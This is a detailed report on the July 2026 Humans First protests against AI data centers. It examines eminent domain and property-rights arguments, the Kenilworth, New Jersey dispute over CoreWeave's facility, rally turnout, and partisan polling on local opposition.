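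A landowner who refuses the power line can be forced to accept towers on the hayfield anyway, which is a loss of liberty in the most ordinary sense. Eminent domain allows a government to take private property without the owner's agreement. Walayat (2026), in *Power companies are using eminent domain to seize land for data centers*, explains that states often delegate this power to utilities. A utility first offers to buy an easement, which is a right to use a strip of the land, and may turn to eminent domain if the owner refuses. Under the Fifth Amendment, the taking must be for "public use" and the owner must get "just compensation."

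Whether a line to a private data center counts as public use depends on how courts read the phrase, and the US Supreme Court has read it broadly. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), it let a Connecticut city take homes for a private development around a facility of the drug company Pfizer. The development was never built, and Pfizer left. The decision was so unpopular that 45 states changed their eminent domain laws. The highest courts of Michigan, Ohio and Oklahoma have forbidden takings that transfer land to another private party purely for economic development.

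Those limits may not help the neighbor much, because courts usually treat a power line as a public service. The supreme courts of South Dakota and Vermont have approved takings by power companies because the lines brought in-state customers at least some energy and a more reliable grid. In 1984 Mississippi's supreme court rejected one, but that line would have run into Louisiana without benefiting anyone in Mississippi. Walayat thinks takings to make the grid more reliable will probably qualify. So the neighbor's best hope is to show that the line would do nothing for other customers in the state. If that fails, the neighbor has to accept the taking in return for payment.

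Townhall (2026) describes a dispute like this in Pennsylvania, where the utility PPL proposed a high-voltage line about 100 feet from a family's home. Other landowners nearby feared that the government would force them to give up land if they refused to sell. Utilities respond that they are legally required to serve new industrial customers, including data centers, and that eminent domain is sometimes the only way to finish a line.

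A forced power line would therefore have been Humans First's easiest example for persuading people who think of liberty as property. Its two-sentence statement is about communities instead. That makes sense for a national protest, because most people who live near a data center will never have a power line across their land. In Kenilworth, for instance, the complaint was about consultation.

### The seller and the builder have liberty too

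The farmer in the example and the company that bought the farm also have rights, so it is unclear whose liberty the neighbors would be protecting if they voted to stop the project.

Dew (2026), in *Stealing land in data center fight*, makes this objection strongly. The article is on the site of the Pacific Legal Foundation, a libertarian law firm, and first ran in the Washington Examiner on the day of the protests. Dew begins with Nashville, where a company had a lawful contract to buy land for a data center. When the zoning fight went badly for the mayor, the mayor filed legislation for the city to take the land by eminent domain so that nobody could build there. Dew calls this an abuse, and argues that a farmer who won't sell and a company that has bought a parcel to build on have "exactly the same right" to decide what happens to their own property.

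Dew is just as opposed to forced sales *for* data centers, and he fears that Congress will eventually allow them, as it did for gas pipelines. In 1942 Congress required federal approval for each new interstate pipeline. Some landowners refused to sell to companies that had this approval, and states wouldn't let out-of-state companies use their procedures for taking land. So in 1947 Congress let any approved pipeline company take the land it needed. The industry points out that less than 2% of easements on recent projects required a forced taking. Dew answers that owners sign because they know the company can take the land anyway, and will probably pay them less if it does.

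That answer gives a good example of domination in Pettit's sense, though Dew doesn't mention Pettit. The company rarely uses its power, but that power still determines the terms of the bargain. The same applies to the neighbor with the hayfield, who might well sign the utility's first decent offer and then appear in the records as a willing seller.

Dew's solution works less well for the hayfield. He argues that data centers don't need eminent domain because a data center is a single building, and if one owner refuses, the company can pay more or go somewhere else. A pipeline has to cross every parcel on its route, so one refusal can block hundreds of miles. But a power line also has to cross every parcel on its route, and a large data center can need a new power line. A consistent defender of property would have to oppose eminent domain for that line too, or explain why electricity is an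 exception.

Other free-market writers object to zoning itself. The Heartland Institute, a think tank, attacks it in RedState's *Zoning Doesn’t Limit Its Destruction to Data Centers* (2026), a century after the Supreme Court upheld zoning in *Village of Euclid v. Ambler Realty*. This is a more basic challenge to Humans First than Dew's, because Nashville's attempt to take land is unusual, while zoning votes are the main way a town gets any say over data centers. If zoning is an attack on property rights, so is most of the local control the group wants.

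One reply is that owning land has never included a right to use it however one likes. Under the common law of nuisance, an owner who sends unreasonable noise or fumes onto neighbors' land violates the neighbors' property rights. Dew's article deals with forced sales and doesn't discuss noise or water. Jander mentions complaints that a Meta data center in Newton County, Georgia, has drained local wells, and if that is true, the well owners have a property claim too. But this reply only justifies limits on the harm. If a company muffled its fans and used little water, residents who still didn't want the building would need another argument.

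A second reply is that the farmer may be asking for a new right. If the county zoned the land for farming, neither the farmer nor anyone who buys the farm has a legal right to put a data center there, so the county takes nothing away by refusing to change the rules. Opponents can easily see it this way. A Washington Examiner op-ed (2026) against a 1.2-gigawatt project in Lower Mount Bethel Township, Pennsylvania, calls property rights "foundational to freedom itself," but uses them to oppose a rezoning that would give the site's owner more freedom to use it. The argument makes sense if it is about the neighbors' homes and their expectation that the farmland next door will stay farmland. Heartland would presumably answer that zoning took the farmer's rights in the first place. That position is consistent, but few homeowners of either party would accept letting anyone build almost anything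 next to them.

Opponents can also reply that they aren't against free markets, because many of these projects rely on government help, such as tax exemptions, NDAs from public officials or power lines that landowners must accept. Humans First called itself "pro-innovation." Two weeks before the protests, the property-rights campaigner Tom DeWeese made a similar defense in *Warning! AI Data Center Promoters Are Lying to Stop Our Opposition!* (2026), complaining that people who are protecting "private property and personal choice" get called Luddites. *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026), an article on the free-market law and economics blog Truth on the Market, concedes part of this argument. It calls some of the resistance exaggerated and hostile to growth, but it accepts that residents may ask about tax abatements and "the integrity of local decision-making," and it acknowledges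 that secrecy has deepened distrust. The reply fails, though, against a company that pays full taxes, announces its plans early and doesn't need a power line forced on landowners.

Opponents also might not defend the same principle if they liked the project. Talking Points Memo, a left-leaning news site, describes townships where angry neighbors faced large landowners who wanted to sell for data centers. An earlier fight there, over solar farms, also set neighbors against landowners, who wanted to lease their land, but the liberals and environmentalists who joined the opposition to data centers love solar farms. Anyone who thinks a town's right to govern itself lets it veto a data center should think it may veto a solar farm too. Similarly, conservatives who defend a farmer's right to refuse a developer should also defend a farmer's right to accept an offer.

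Dew is right about Nashville, I think most readers of Locke would say, and the case exposes a gap in the Humans First statement.

Read literally, a right of each community to decide "whether or not to have a data center" would let a city seize land from a lawful buyer, which is the same power used to run a transmission line across a hayfield. Under a narrower version, residents could insist on early disclosure, refuse a rezoning or a tax break, and limit noise and water use, but they couldn't take the land. Humans First would also have to explain why it thinks a town may refuse data centers but a state should not impose a moratorium, even though rivers and power grids cross town lines.

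### Which words the left also used

Much of the group's vocabulary was already common on the left. In December 2025 the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen published *Reining in Big Tech*, a report on data centers by Noel and Pazik. It criticizes building "without adequate oversight, transparency, or accountability" and warns of "unchecked expansion." Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quoted one of its authors on the "backroom deals" that technology companies were making with utilities and officials. Humans First used "backroom deals" on its protest site six months later, and Kremer called for protests against "unchecked and unwanted expansion." These are stock phrases in American politics, so the overlap doesn't show that anyone copied, but it does show that neither side had to change its language much to make this complaint.

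The same is true of local control, which people often think of as a conservative cause. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues in *Establish Federal Deference to State and Local Power* that Congress should keep permits for data centers "firmly under state and local control" and make clear that a president can't use emergency powers to override local zoning. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance's podcast series *The Data Centers Are Coming* describes a fight in Northern Virginia for "land, autonomy, and transparency." Three days after the protests, the progressive Roosevelt Institute published *Empowering the South or Draining It?* (2026), about "broken accountability structures" in the South.

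The left usually calls what is at stake "democracy." Senator Bernie Sanders said that a pause in construction would give Americans "time to defend our democracy" (quoted in The Patriot Post, 2026). An October opinion article in Common Dreams, *Trump Is Plotting With the Tech Invaders Against Ordinary People* (2026), says that data centers take land, water, electricity and "democratic control" from people. Humans First could have written "democracy" instead of "liberty" in its July statement without changing the argument, since it was complaining that communities had no say. A protester in Atlanta made the same point without using either word, on a sign that read: "Georgia never voted for hyperscale AI data centers."

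"Liberty" is one of the words that mark the statement as conservative, and "infringement" probably helps, because Americans know it from the Second Amendment's guarantee of the right to bear arms. The protest site is more plainly conservative. Its heroes are "patriots" from rural places "long forgotten by urban elites," and their fight is to "take our country back from Big AI." Without those phrases and the line about "conservative values," much of the text could appear in a Public Citizen leaflet. The leaflet would also mention climate change, though, which the site left off its list of data centers' dangers even though it included air pollution.

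The two sides differ more over whom to blame. Common Dreams accuses Trump and his Environmental Protection Agency of siding with billionaires against ordinary people. Kremer attacks billionaires too, but she told Transformer that Big Tech had "built a moat around the White House." In her account, the companies are keeping Trump's supporters from reaching him. A progressive and a Humans First supporter could agree completely about secrecy and accountability and still disagree about whether the president was part of the problem.

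### Did the wording persuade anyone?

The protests are poor evidence of what Humans First meant, since local opposition came first and the people Transformer met in Kenilworth knew little about the group beyond its name. One of the organizers there, Renee Spaziani, who identifies with neither left nor right, did say "My rights are being stripped away from me." She could have taken that from the group's material, but an American angry at a town council could easily talk about rights without having read it.

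Turnout doesn't show whether the appeal to liberty persuaded people either. Local organizers told Reuters that fewer people came than they had expected in some rural areas, where the appeal to forgotten rural patriots should have worked best, but heat, rain, short notice or a long drive could each explain that. Polls that find broad opposition to data centers don't show whether the talk of liberty persuaded anyone, because they measure what people think of the buildings.

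Researchers could separate these things by randomly giving some voters a message about liberty, others a message about electricity bills or water, and others no message, then comparing how many in each group opposed a local project or were willing to attend a hearing. Work on other issues gives some reason to expect an effect. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer's *From Gulf to Bridge* (2015) found that political arguments on subjects such as same-sex marriage and military spending were typically more persuasive when they appealed to the moral values of the people they were meant to win over. That would favor talking to conservatives about liberty and patriotism. But those arguments were meant to change people's minds, and most people near a proposed data center may already be against it. For them, it would be more useful to test whether the word "liberty" makes anyone more likely to attend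 a hearing, and whether "patriots" makes anyone on the left less likely to.

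## Who came to the rallies, and did left and right stand together?

Left and right stood together in Kenilworth, New Jersey, where reporters met a Trump supporter, a man who runs an anti-Trump protest, and an organizer who identifies with neither side. Accounts from other towns show less of this. Most of those rallies drew about a dozen people, and either the crowd seemed to lean one way or nobody recorded its politics.

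### How many people came

Nobody seems to have published a national attendance figure. Local organizers told Reuters that turnout was lower than they had expected in some rural areas and in major cities such as Atlanta, but Barron, the Humans First spokesman, said, "We were thrilled with the turnout." The local organizers' account is probably more reliable, since they had nothing to gain from saying that turnout fell short.

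Someone present estimated the crowd at six of the rallies. Besides Reuters, Steidler and the three reporters in Kenilworth, The Verge's *The right-wing boomers protesting data centers* describes a rally in Spring Hill, Florida, and FOX 5 Atlanta's *Data center protest held at Georgia Capitol as part of nationwide demonstration* (2026) describes the one in Atlanta.

| Place | Who described it | Crowd | Politics |
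|---|---|---|---|
| El Centro, California | An organizer, to Reuters | About 50 | The organizer leans left; residents called the issue nonpartisan |
| Kenilworth, New Jersey | Transformer, Spitfire News, The New Republic | More than 30, more than 40, and "dozens" | Democrats, Republicans and people unhappy with both parties |
| Charles Town, West Virginia | Steidler | 2 at the start, 12 to 15 at the peak | Two people showed Democratic or anti-Republican views; the rest unknown |
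| Atlanta, Georgia | Reuters, FOX 5 Atlanta | About a dozen | Not reported |
| Tyler, Texas | Reuters | About a dozen | The organizer is a "political nomad"; the rest unknown |
| Spring Hill, Florida | The Verge | Just under a dozen | Trump voters |

The El Centro figure comes from Ivan DelSol, who helped lead the protest, and organizers tend to overestimate turnout. (Reuters says only that this protest was in Imperial County, but it is almost certainly the one Dodd covered in El Centro, the county seat.) Steidler's figure may be too low, because the rally began at 10:30 and he left shortly after 11:00.

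The six rallies drew about 130 to 140 people in total, or roughly 22 each. At that average, 142 rallies would have drawn about 3,100. But four of the six had only about a dozen people each, and if that was typical, the total was closer to 1,700. The six aren't a random sample. Reporters are less likely to write about a rally where nobody shows up, though they could also have missed a big one. A few thousand people nationwide seems a reasonable guess, and tens of thousands would be surprising.

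The same cause drew much bigger crowds to local meetings. In May about 200 people packed a historic schoolhouse in Citrus County, Florida, to hear how to fight a proposed industrial park for data centers, according to the Miami Herald. Fewer than a dozen came to the July 18 rally in Spring Hill, in neighboring Hernando County. The difference is most likely because Citrus County had a proposal to stop, while Hernando's commissioners had unanimously approved a one-year moratorium in June. The Citrus organizers had also promoted their meeting heavily, with posts on Facebook and Nextdoor, a flea market booth and volunteers carrying clipboards around the neighborhoods.

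Texas had similar crowds at events that were not part of the July 18 protests. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that several dozen people came to a regular county commissioners' meeting in Leon County, including a nurse practitioner who had voted for Trump three times and was new to activism. About 160 people at a Democratic Party event in Amarillo booed when a candidate brought up data centers, according to Fortune (2026).

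People seem to turn out when officials are about to decide something near their homes or when their own party invites them, and a national day of protest involves neither. Temperatures were also above 100 degrees in Imperial County that Saturday, and New Jersey had wildfire smoke and flooding. So the small crowds are weak evidence about how many Americans oppose data centers, but they do suggest that Humans First couldn't yet draw a large crowd just by setting a date.

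### Trump voters in one town, Democrats in another

The Spring Hill rally was the most clearly conservative of those reported in detail. A local group, No Data Centers Hernando County, set up a table outside the library with flyers and a petition. In The Verge's interview *The left and right agree on one thing*, its reporter Gaby Del Valle described the people she spoke to in Florida as "proud Trump voters." Many were worried about groundwater and PFAS, long-lasting industrial pollutants known as "forever chemicals." Del Valle was struck to hear "deeply conservative women" talk about local ecology, which she would not have expected from Republican politics five or ten years earlier.

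Their other complaints were about growth and about AI itself. One woman didn't want a "big blight" on the hills of a fairly rural community. A woman whose friend had dropped her, supposedly on ChatGPT's advice, was worried about what chatbots do to friendships. Another worked in IT and had no objection to the hundred or so smaller data centers that Florida already has. At the end of the rally, a land use expert spoke for about an hour and a half on how to write zoning ordinances that keep hyperscale data centers out.

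Steidler saw a different crowd in Charles Town. Nearly everyone was a senior citizen, and they held their signs quietly, apart from one person who briefly chanted "No GOP data centers." Another wore a T-shirt supporting a Democrat running for the state legislature. A passerby told Steidler, "I guess they got tired of No Kings," meaning the mass protests against Trump. From this Steidler concluded that there was "no evidence that Humans First is a conservative organization."

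That doesn't follow, because the politics of the people who attend a rally don't establish the politics of its organizer. Two of the dozen or so people there had shown their politics, and the conclusion wouldn't follow even if all the others were Democrats too. Humans First had told Axios that the day was meant to give "grassroots Americans, particularly grassroots conservatives," a voice. If Charles Town was typical, the group is conservative but didn't reach the audience it wanted. Steidler supports data centers and went looking for weaknesses, but he described what he saw in enough detail that readers can use his observations even if they reject his conclusion.

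In El Centro, a resident named Jocelyne Garcia told Dodd that data centers were "definitely a nonpartisan issue" because climate change "does not discriminate against anybody," a reason most Republicans would not give. An artist from nearby Holtville called climate change the biggest threat right now. Another resident, Jake Tison, talked about dirty air and the data centers' diesel-type backup generators, which he thought could number a thousand or more in the valley. Protesters elsewhere also call the issue nonpartisan, and they may well be right. But Dodd did not report how anyone in the crowd voted, so Garcia's statement doesn't show that both parties were there.

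Coverage of the Atlanta and Tyler rallies included even less about participants' politics. Jake Watts, a volunteer in Atlanta, told Reuters that the participants had come from smaller Georgia towns where companies are building the largest data centers. One of them, Debra Davis of Coweta County, told FOX 5 Atlanta that a developer might build directly behind her home, on wetlands and old forest. FOX 5 also cited Georgia Tech research that may help explain who made the trip. The researchers found that counties that open data centers gain jobs and income, but metropolitan areas gain more than rural towns, and local electricity prices rise by about 5%. In Tyler, Eva Cardona, the "political nomad" who organized the rally, said she was alarmed by the growth of unregulated AI, but nobody reported what the other participants thought.

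Trump voters protested in Spring Hill and people on the left protested in El Centro, and some at each rally wanted an outright ban. This is good evidence that they shared an opinion but weaker evidence that they acted together, because the rallies were on the same day but about 2,000 miles apart, so the two groups never had to stand alongside each other.

### The dispute in Kenilworth

Kenilworth has fewer than 8,500 people and is, according to Spitfire News, "something of a Republican pocket in blue New Jersey." CoreWeave is building a 392,600-square-foot data center on the former Merck campus there, according to Inside Climate News' *Amid Affordability Crisis, New Jersey Hands $250 Million Tax Break*. The center will have a capacity of 250 megawatts and should be finished in 2027, according to CommercialSearch's *CoreWeave Lands $555M for $1.8B New Jersey Project*.

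New Jersey's Economic Development Authority (NJEDA) approved CoreWeave's $250 million tax credit on November 12, 2025. The credit took half of a $500 million fund and is the only award on the official list, NJEDA's *Next NJ Program* (2026). sjclimate.news reported that the company promised 143 jobs in its application, so the credit works out to about $1.75 million per job.

States usually defend such credits by arguing that the project would otherwise have gone somewhere else. That is harder to argue here because, according to CommercialSearch, construction began in September, two months before the award. However, CoreWeave may have been confident of getting the money, and The New Republic reports that the company broke ground in November. In June 2026, after months of backlash, Governor Mikie Sherrill's office paused the program for a review, according to Keating (2026). NJEDA now lists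 the program as closed but still has CoreWeave's award on record.

Residents mostly complained that nobody had told them about the data center. Alyssa Magnifico, 22, found out when noisy construction began about 200 feet from her house. People brought cowbells and whistles to a meeting in May, and many said the project had surprised them (Yates, 2026, *Community rallies against construction of giant data center in small NJ town*). "The council says 'Oh, residents were informed.' No one was informed," Renee Spaziani told Spitfire News.

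The council could point to several public steps, from CoreWeave's announcement the previous August to the planning board's agenda for April 28, which listed the data center, according to News 12 (2026). But residents would have noticed these only if they were following company announcements or planning agendas. Both sides can be telling the truth if the council means the information was available and the residents mean nobody brought it to them.

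Many of the opponents also live outside Kenilworth. The site borders Union, a suburb of about 64,000 people, where Magnifico and Spaziani live. The residents' *Petition to halt the Kenilworth AI data center* begins with its author's lifelong ties to Union County and lists four towns, none of them Kenilworth. According to Spaziani, officials dismissed the critics at one meeting by claiming no Kenilworth residents were present, although two young women from the borough had got up to speak.

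Kenilworth's council answers to Kenilworth's voters, and it isn't obvious that people from other towns should be able to overrule them. But some people in Union live closer to the construction than the council members do, and they will hear the noise while their town gets none of the property taxes. Spitfire News found the protesters united in wanting to recall and replace the council members who had approved the project. Magnifico and Spaziani could campaign for that but couldn't vote for it. For them, having "no say" is close to literally true, and more openness from Kenilworth's council wouldn't change that.

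Mayor Linda Karlovitch defended the project on taxes and water. She also told News 12 that the utility, PSE&G, had carried out studies "to ensure Coreweave won't impact the local grid." Such studies can show that the local wires will carry the extra load, but not that electricity will stay cheap, because prices also depend on demand across the region. Spitfire News reported that local independent journalists had found that CoreWeave wrote the mayor's talking points. The points could still be accurate, but residents who already thought the council was working for the company were unlikely to trust them.

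By July the opponents had formed the Union County Residents Alliance Coalition, and their protest on July 18, a national protest date, followed months of earlier ones. *Union County Residents Protest Proposed AI Data Center in Kenilworth* (Queally, 2026) reported that dozens of people from across the county rallied outside borough hall on May 6. Teenagers had gone door to door explaining the project to adults. Members used New Jersey's public records law to obtain a map from the developer, and Spaziani told News 12 that it showed an intention to build two more data centers and a substation, none of them approved. The coalition had also advertised a rally before the July 1 council meeting.

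### One rally, three reporters

The rally took place outside the municipal building during a flood watch, in smoke from Canadian wildfires. Passing drivers honked, and somebody had chalked "NO AI" on the ground. At one o'clock the protesters set off toward the CoreWeave site as it began to pour. Spaziani pointed out Toni, who lives next to the construction, uses a wheelchair and had brought her oxygen tank. Spaziani told the crowd through a megaphone that if Toni could be there, everyone else could keep going.

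Transformer counted more than 30 protesters and Spitfire News more than 40. Both counts can be right, since people came and went in the rain. The reporters differed more in whom they talked to than in how many people they counted.

The New Republic focused on Jennifer Wilkes, from nearby Roselle Park, and Tony Faber, from Scotch Plains. Wilkes supports Trump and, in many or most circumstances, his immigration enforcement agency, ICE. Faber, who runs the anti-Trump protest, wore a shirt that said "Free Palestine." He hoped the fight would break New Jersey's system of corporate tax breaks, and he saw it as an opportunity for the Democratic Party. Wilkes was pleased that CoreWeave had "brought our political parties together." As the protest broke up, she told the reporter she was worried about "hardcore Muslims taking over New York City." Then she went over to Faber, looked at his shirt and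 said she agreed with it.

Spitfire News talked mainly to people from Union. Magnifico and her friends lean left and don't use generative AI, though she said council members had accused them of using it to prepare their remarks. Wanda España uses it at work, but objected to the electricity and water use and the lack of a vote. "Had they put this to a vote, I'm sure it would not have passed," she said. Transformer's reporter asked people along the line about their politics and heard from Democrats, Republicans and people who had issues with both parties.

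A fourth observer disagreed. A New York Post writer, who thinks the hazards of AI are greatly exaggerated and wore a jacket from the libertarian Cato Institute, told The New Republic's reporter, "It looks like mostly lefties here." The reporter didn't think so and had noticed shirts with religious and family slogans, but those are only a rough guide to how people vote.

The Post writer and the three reporters could all have been describing the same crowd. If 30 of the 40 protesters were on the left, five on the right and five neither, the Post writer would be correct about "mostly," and the reporters would be correct that the group was mixed. Nobody took a count that would rule this out. Wilkes is the only named protester in the three accounts who is identified as a Trump supporter. Reporters also have a reason to quote someone like her, because a Trump supporter who makes friends with a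 man in a "Free Palestine" shirt is a more unusual story than a liberal who dislikes a tech company.

One honest report of Wilkes and Faber on the same sidewalk is enough to show shared action in Kenilworth, but even many such reports couldn't show what share of the protesters nationwide were Republicans. The reports cover six sites, about 4% of the 142, and convenience strongly influenced which ones were covered. Spitfire News went to the closest rally, and Steidler looked for one near home.

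There doesn't seem to be a survey of participants, which could have answered the question. Surveying any single site would have been fairly easy, since a volunteer can hand a form to everyone at a rally of 12. Reaching enough randomly chosen sites on one Saturday would have been hard. The boundaries of the day are also a little unclear, so a survey would have had to decide whether to count crowds like the one in Lubbock on July 18. *The most cross-partisan issue I've ever seen in my life* (Levy, 2026) includes a photograph of Clayton Tucker, the Democratic candidate for Texas agriculture commissioner, speaking at that rally.

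### What the protesters knew about Humans First

Left and right may have found it easier to stand together in Kenilworth because few of them knew much about Humans First, which had called the protest. Wilkes did not recognize the name, and she called the idea that the protest was astroturf "the most asinine thing you can say." Most of the protesters Transformer spoke to knew little more than the name.

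Some prospective protesters looked up Humans First beforehand and emailed Spaziani. They described themselves as progressives and worried that the group was closely aligned with conservative movements and might also stand for white nationalism, ICE, war and attacks on women's rights. Spaziani dismissed their concerns. Transformer doesn't say whether they came anyway.

If they stayed home, the crowd in Kenilworth looked more united than the town's opposition really was, because the people most bothered by the alliance were missing. Some conservatives may also have stayed home after hearing that the local activists were left-leaning students. A reporter at a rally can interview only people who were willing to join the others there, or who never thought about who else was coming.

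Local leadership probably helped too. The Union County Residents Alliance Coalition led the rally, and the signs that Spitfire News recorded were aimed at CoreWeave, the council and the mayor. A progressive who would never march for Amy Kremer could still march for the coalition. Spitfire's reporter had written critically about Humans First in March, but she came away thinking that the group had an edge over politicians who simply declare moratoriums or repeat talking points.

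The connection was closer in some other towns. FOX 5 Atlanta describes Watts, the volunteer at the Georgia Capitol, as a Humans First activist. The IT worker whom Del Valle interviewed in Florida had found the group's organizing through Facebook and saw the irony in that.

The opposition in Kenilworth continued after July. The short item *Angry residents in this NJ town are seeking neighboring data center bans* (FRANKBRILLJR, 2026) describes a woman there who had not known about the data center until it was under construction. By November, the group she formed was warning neighboring towns and winning bans on construction there. Residents were still fighting the project at a town hall on December 2. *City Pushes $1.8B AI Data Center Deal Before Residents Can READ IT* (Mark, 2026) includes a livestream of the meeting. Residents had been making the complaint in that title since the spring.

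## Do Republican and Democratic voters oppose data centers equally, and for the same reasons?

By the summer of 2026, most Democrats and roughly half of Republicans opposed a data center near their homes, with a gap usually around 15 points. Democrats also felt more strongly about it. Voters in both parties had much the same complaints, but Democrats were a good deal more likely to see harm to the environment, while Republicans worried about electricity bills at least as much as Democrats did.

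### The gap between the parties

Gallup first polled Americans about data centers on March 2–18, 2026, asking whether they would favor or oppose "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence." Jones (2026) reported in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* that 71% were opposed, including 48% who were strongly opposed. Only 53% opposed a nuclear power plant in their area. Majorities of both parties opposed a local data center, but 56% of Democrats were strongly opposed, compared with 39% of Republicans.

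Later polls showed a similar gap. Reuters and the polling company Ipsos polled 4,531 people in early June, as reported by the energy news site BOE Report (2026). The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,320 adult citizens from June 16 to July 19 (*Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, 2026). Politico's July poll grouped people by their 2024 vote, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* (2026). The Pew Research Center ran the largest survey, of 10,548 adults from July 20 to August 9, and Pogorelec (2026) gives the results by party in *Americans' views on data centers have turned more negative*.

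| Poll | Answer | Everyone | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, March | Strongly oppose one in their area | 48% | 56% | 39% | 17 points |
| Reuters/Ipsos, June | Oppose one in their community | 57% | About 67% | About 50% | About 17 points |
| Annenberg, June–July | Oppose new ones in their area | 61% | 69% | 54% | 15 points |
| Politico, July | Oppose one within three miles | – | 53% (Harris voters) | 33% (Trump voters) | 20 points |
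| Pew, July–August | Uncomfortable with a new one in their area | 60% | 68% | 54% | 14 points |

Majorities of both parties oppose data centers, but Democrats do so more often. In Annenberg's survey, 69% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans were opponents. Among equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, Republicans would therefore make up 44% of opponents, or 41% of strong opponents by Gallup's figures. If people protested in proportion to how strongly they felt, a crowd of a dozen partisans would include about five Republicans. Individual protests can differ widely from this, as the rally of Trump voters in Spring Hill, Florida, did, because people protest near home and towns differ in their politics.

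The Republican majority is less certain than the Democratic one. Annenberg's margin of error is 3.5 points for the whole sample and larger for each party, so although it found 54% among Republicans, the true share could be a little under half. Pew's 54% is fairly reliable because its sample is large, but it measures discomfort, which is milder than opposition.

Trump's most loyal supporters were the least opposed to data centers. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) quoted a CNBC poll in late October in which 80% of Democrats opposed an AI data center near their home. Among people who identified with Trump's MAGA movement, more opposed one within 10 miles (40%) than supported one (29%). Support was lower, at 24%, among all Republicans and people who lean Republican. MAGA supporters' weaker opposition is a difficulty for Humans First, which most wants to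 reach them.

Liberal Democrats account for much of the gap between the parties. Pew found that 81% of them were uncomfortable with a new data center in their area. If liberals are about half of all Democrats, about 55% of other Democrats were uncomfortable, nearly the same as the Republican figure. Pew's January survey showed the same pattern on home energy costs, with moderate and conservative Democrats much closer to Republicans than to liberal Democrats. Gramlich, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) reported in *How Americans view data centers’ impact in key areas* that 57% of liberal Democrats thought data centers were mostly bad for these costs, compared with 35% of moderate and conservative Democrats and 33% of Republicans.

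*Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (NationofChange, 2026) describes a poll of 2,045 registered voters, which Embold Research conducted by text message on August 8–13 for Heatmap Pro, part of the climate news site Heatmap. Three-quarters were opposed. TechRadar (2026) reports net support (support minus opposition) of minus 75 among Democrats and minus 43 among Republicans. Net support falls two points for every one percent of voters who move from support to opposition. If equal shares of each party were undecided, the 32-point gap in net support is therefore a 16-point gap in opposition, about the same as in the other polls.

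### Why the figures differ

The polls' results seem to differ mainly because pollsters treat people without a firm view differently. Gallup offered four answers, from "strongly favor" to "strongly oppose," with nothing in the middle; 71% were opposed and only about 2% gave no opinion. Annenberg counted people who neither supported nor opposed local data centers. In its February and March survey, which overlapped with Gallup's, 49% were opposed and 21% in favor, so about 30% took no side. Among people who did take a side, opposition was 72% in Gallup's poll and 70% in Annenberg's.

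A poll can also leave out undecided voters. According to Pluribus News, 71% of voters in a Marquette Law School poll said the costs of data centers outweigh the benefits, and 29% said the opposite. Those figures add up to 100%, so readers can't tell from them how many voters had never thought about the issue.

The distance given in a poll question matters less than one might expect. In October, 63% of voters in CNBC's poll didn't want an AI data center nearby. Politico's *Poll* (2026) reported that only half of its respondents that month opposed one within three miles. A nearer building should face more opposition, so something else must explain the difference, probably the sample or the choice of answers.

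Mentioning AI may add a few points. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project*, at the University of Virginia, asked 3,200 Americans about a data center "to support artificial intelligence," and about 65% opposed one. That is only slightly above Annenberg's 61%, for a question about new data centers generally. (Annenberg's survey was about AI, though, so its respondents may have had AI in mind anyway.)

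The Economist and the pollster YouGov asked whether building more data centers was good or bad for the country, defining them without mentioning AI as "large facilities housing computer servers for storing and transmitting data." The Common Sense's *Americans Divided On New Data Centers* (2026) reported net ratings in early June of minus 46 among Harris voters and minus 10 among Trump voters. So Trump voters were slightly negative even without a reminder of AI. YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026) reported that by the end of August, 51% of Americans called new data centers bad for the country and 20% called them good.

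Some poll questions describe who is building data centers or the need for them. In June, Rasmussen Reports told voters that the "computer industry" was building "massive data centers needed to meet the demand" from AI (*Questions*, 2026). "Massive" could put people off and "needed" could win them over, so the overall effect is hard to guess, but support is unusually high in Rasmussen's polls. In its survey of 1,045 likely voters on November 15–17, after the midterm elections, 35% would support a local data center and 57% would oppose one (*57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*).

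The best result for data centers among Republicans came from the real estate company Redfin (2026), which reported that 49% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats would support an AI data center in their neighborhood. Overall, 47% of respondents were opposed and 38% in favor. Redfin published these figures in May 2026, but Ipsos had conducted the survey in November 2025, before much of the public turned against data centers. Redfin's *Most Americans Say “Not in My Backyard” to AI Data Centers* (2026) reported that when Ipsos asked 4,000 residents again in May, 53% were opposed and 34% in favor. Inman (2026), a real estate news site, described the 47% figure as a year old, but the two surveys were only six months apart.

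Another reason to be careful with Redfin's figures for smaller groups is that its results by age conflict with Annenberg's. In Redfin's November survey, about half of millennials and Gen Z supported a data center nearby, compared with only 22% of baby boomers. In Annenberg's survey, adults under 30 were the most opposed, at 70%. Young people could have changed their minds that much in eight months, but a difference between the samples seems more likely. If so, Redfin's 49% figure for Republicans may be inaccurate too.

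Opposition was clearly lower in two polls than in the rest. In an August survey by the pollster Public First and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that usually favors the technology industry, 46% opposed new data centers in their communities and 26% supported them. Even so, ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) ranks them last among ten kinds of development, far behind solar farms, which 47% supported. In a June poll by Milltown, 38% would support a data center near their home and 34% would oppose one, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). Milltown's poll is best treated as an outlier because so many others show more opposition than support.

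### How opinion changed during the year

Opposition grew quickly whichever question pollsters asked. In Heatmap's polls, it rose from 42% in September 2025 to 51% in February and about 70% by June, as Futurism reported, and then to 75% in August. In Politico's, it rose from 28% in January to 50% in October.

Some of the rise in negative views comes from people hearing about data centers for the first time. *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that the share of adults who thought data centers were mostly bad for the environment rose from 39% in Pew's January survey to 54% in its summer survey. Over the same period, the share who had never heard of data centers fell from a quarter to 12%. Among those who had heard of them, the rise was from about 52% to 61%, or 9 points instead of 15. For quality of life nearby, the same calculation gives a rise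 of about 16 points, so most of that change was in people's opinions rather than in how many had heard of data centers.

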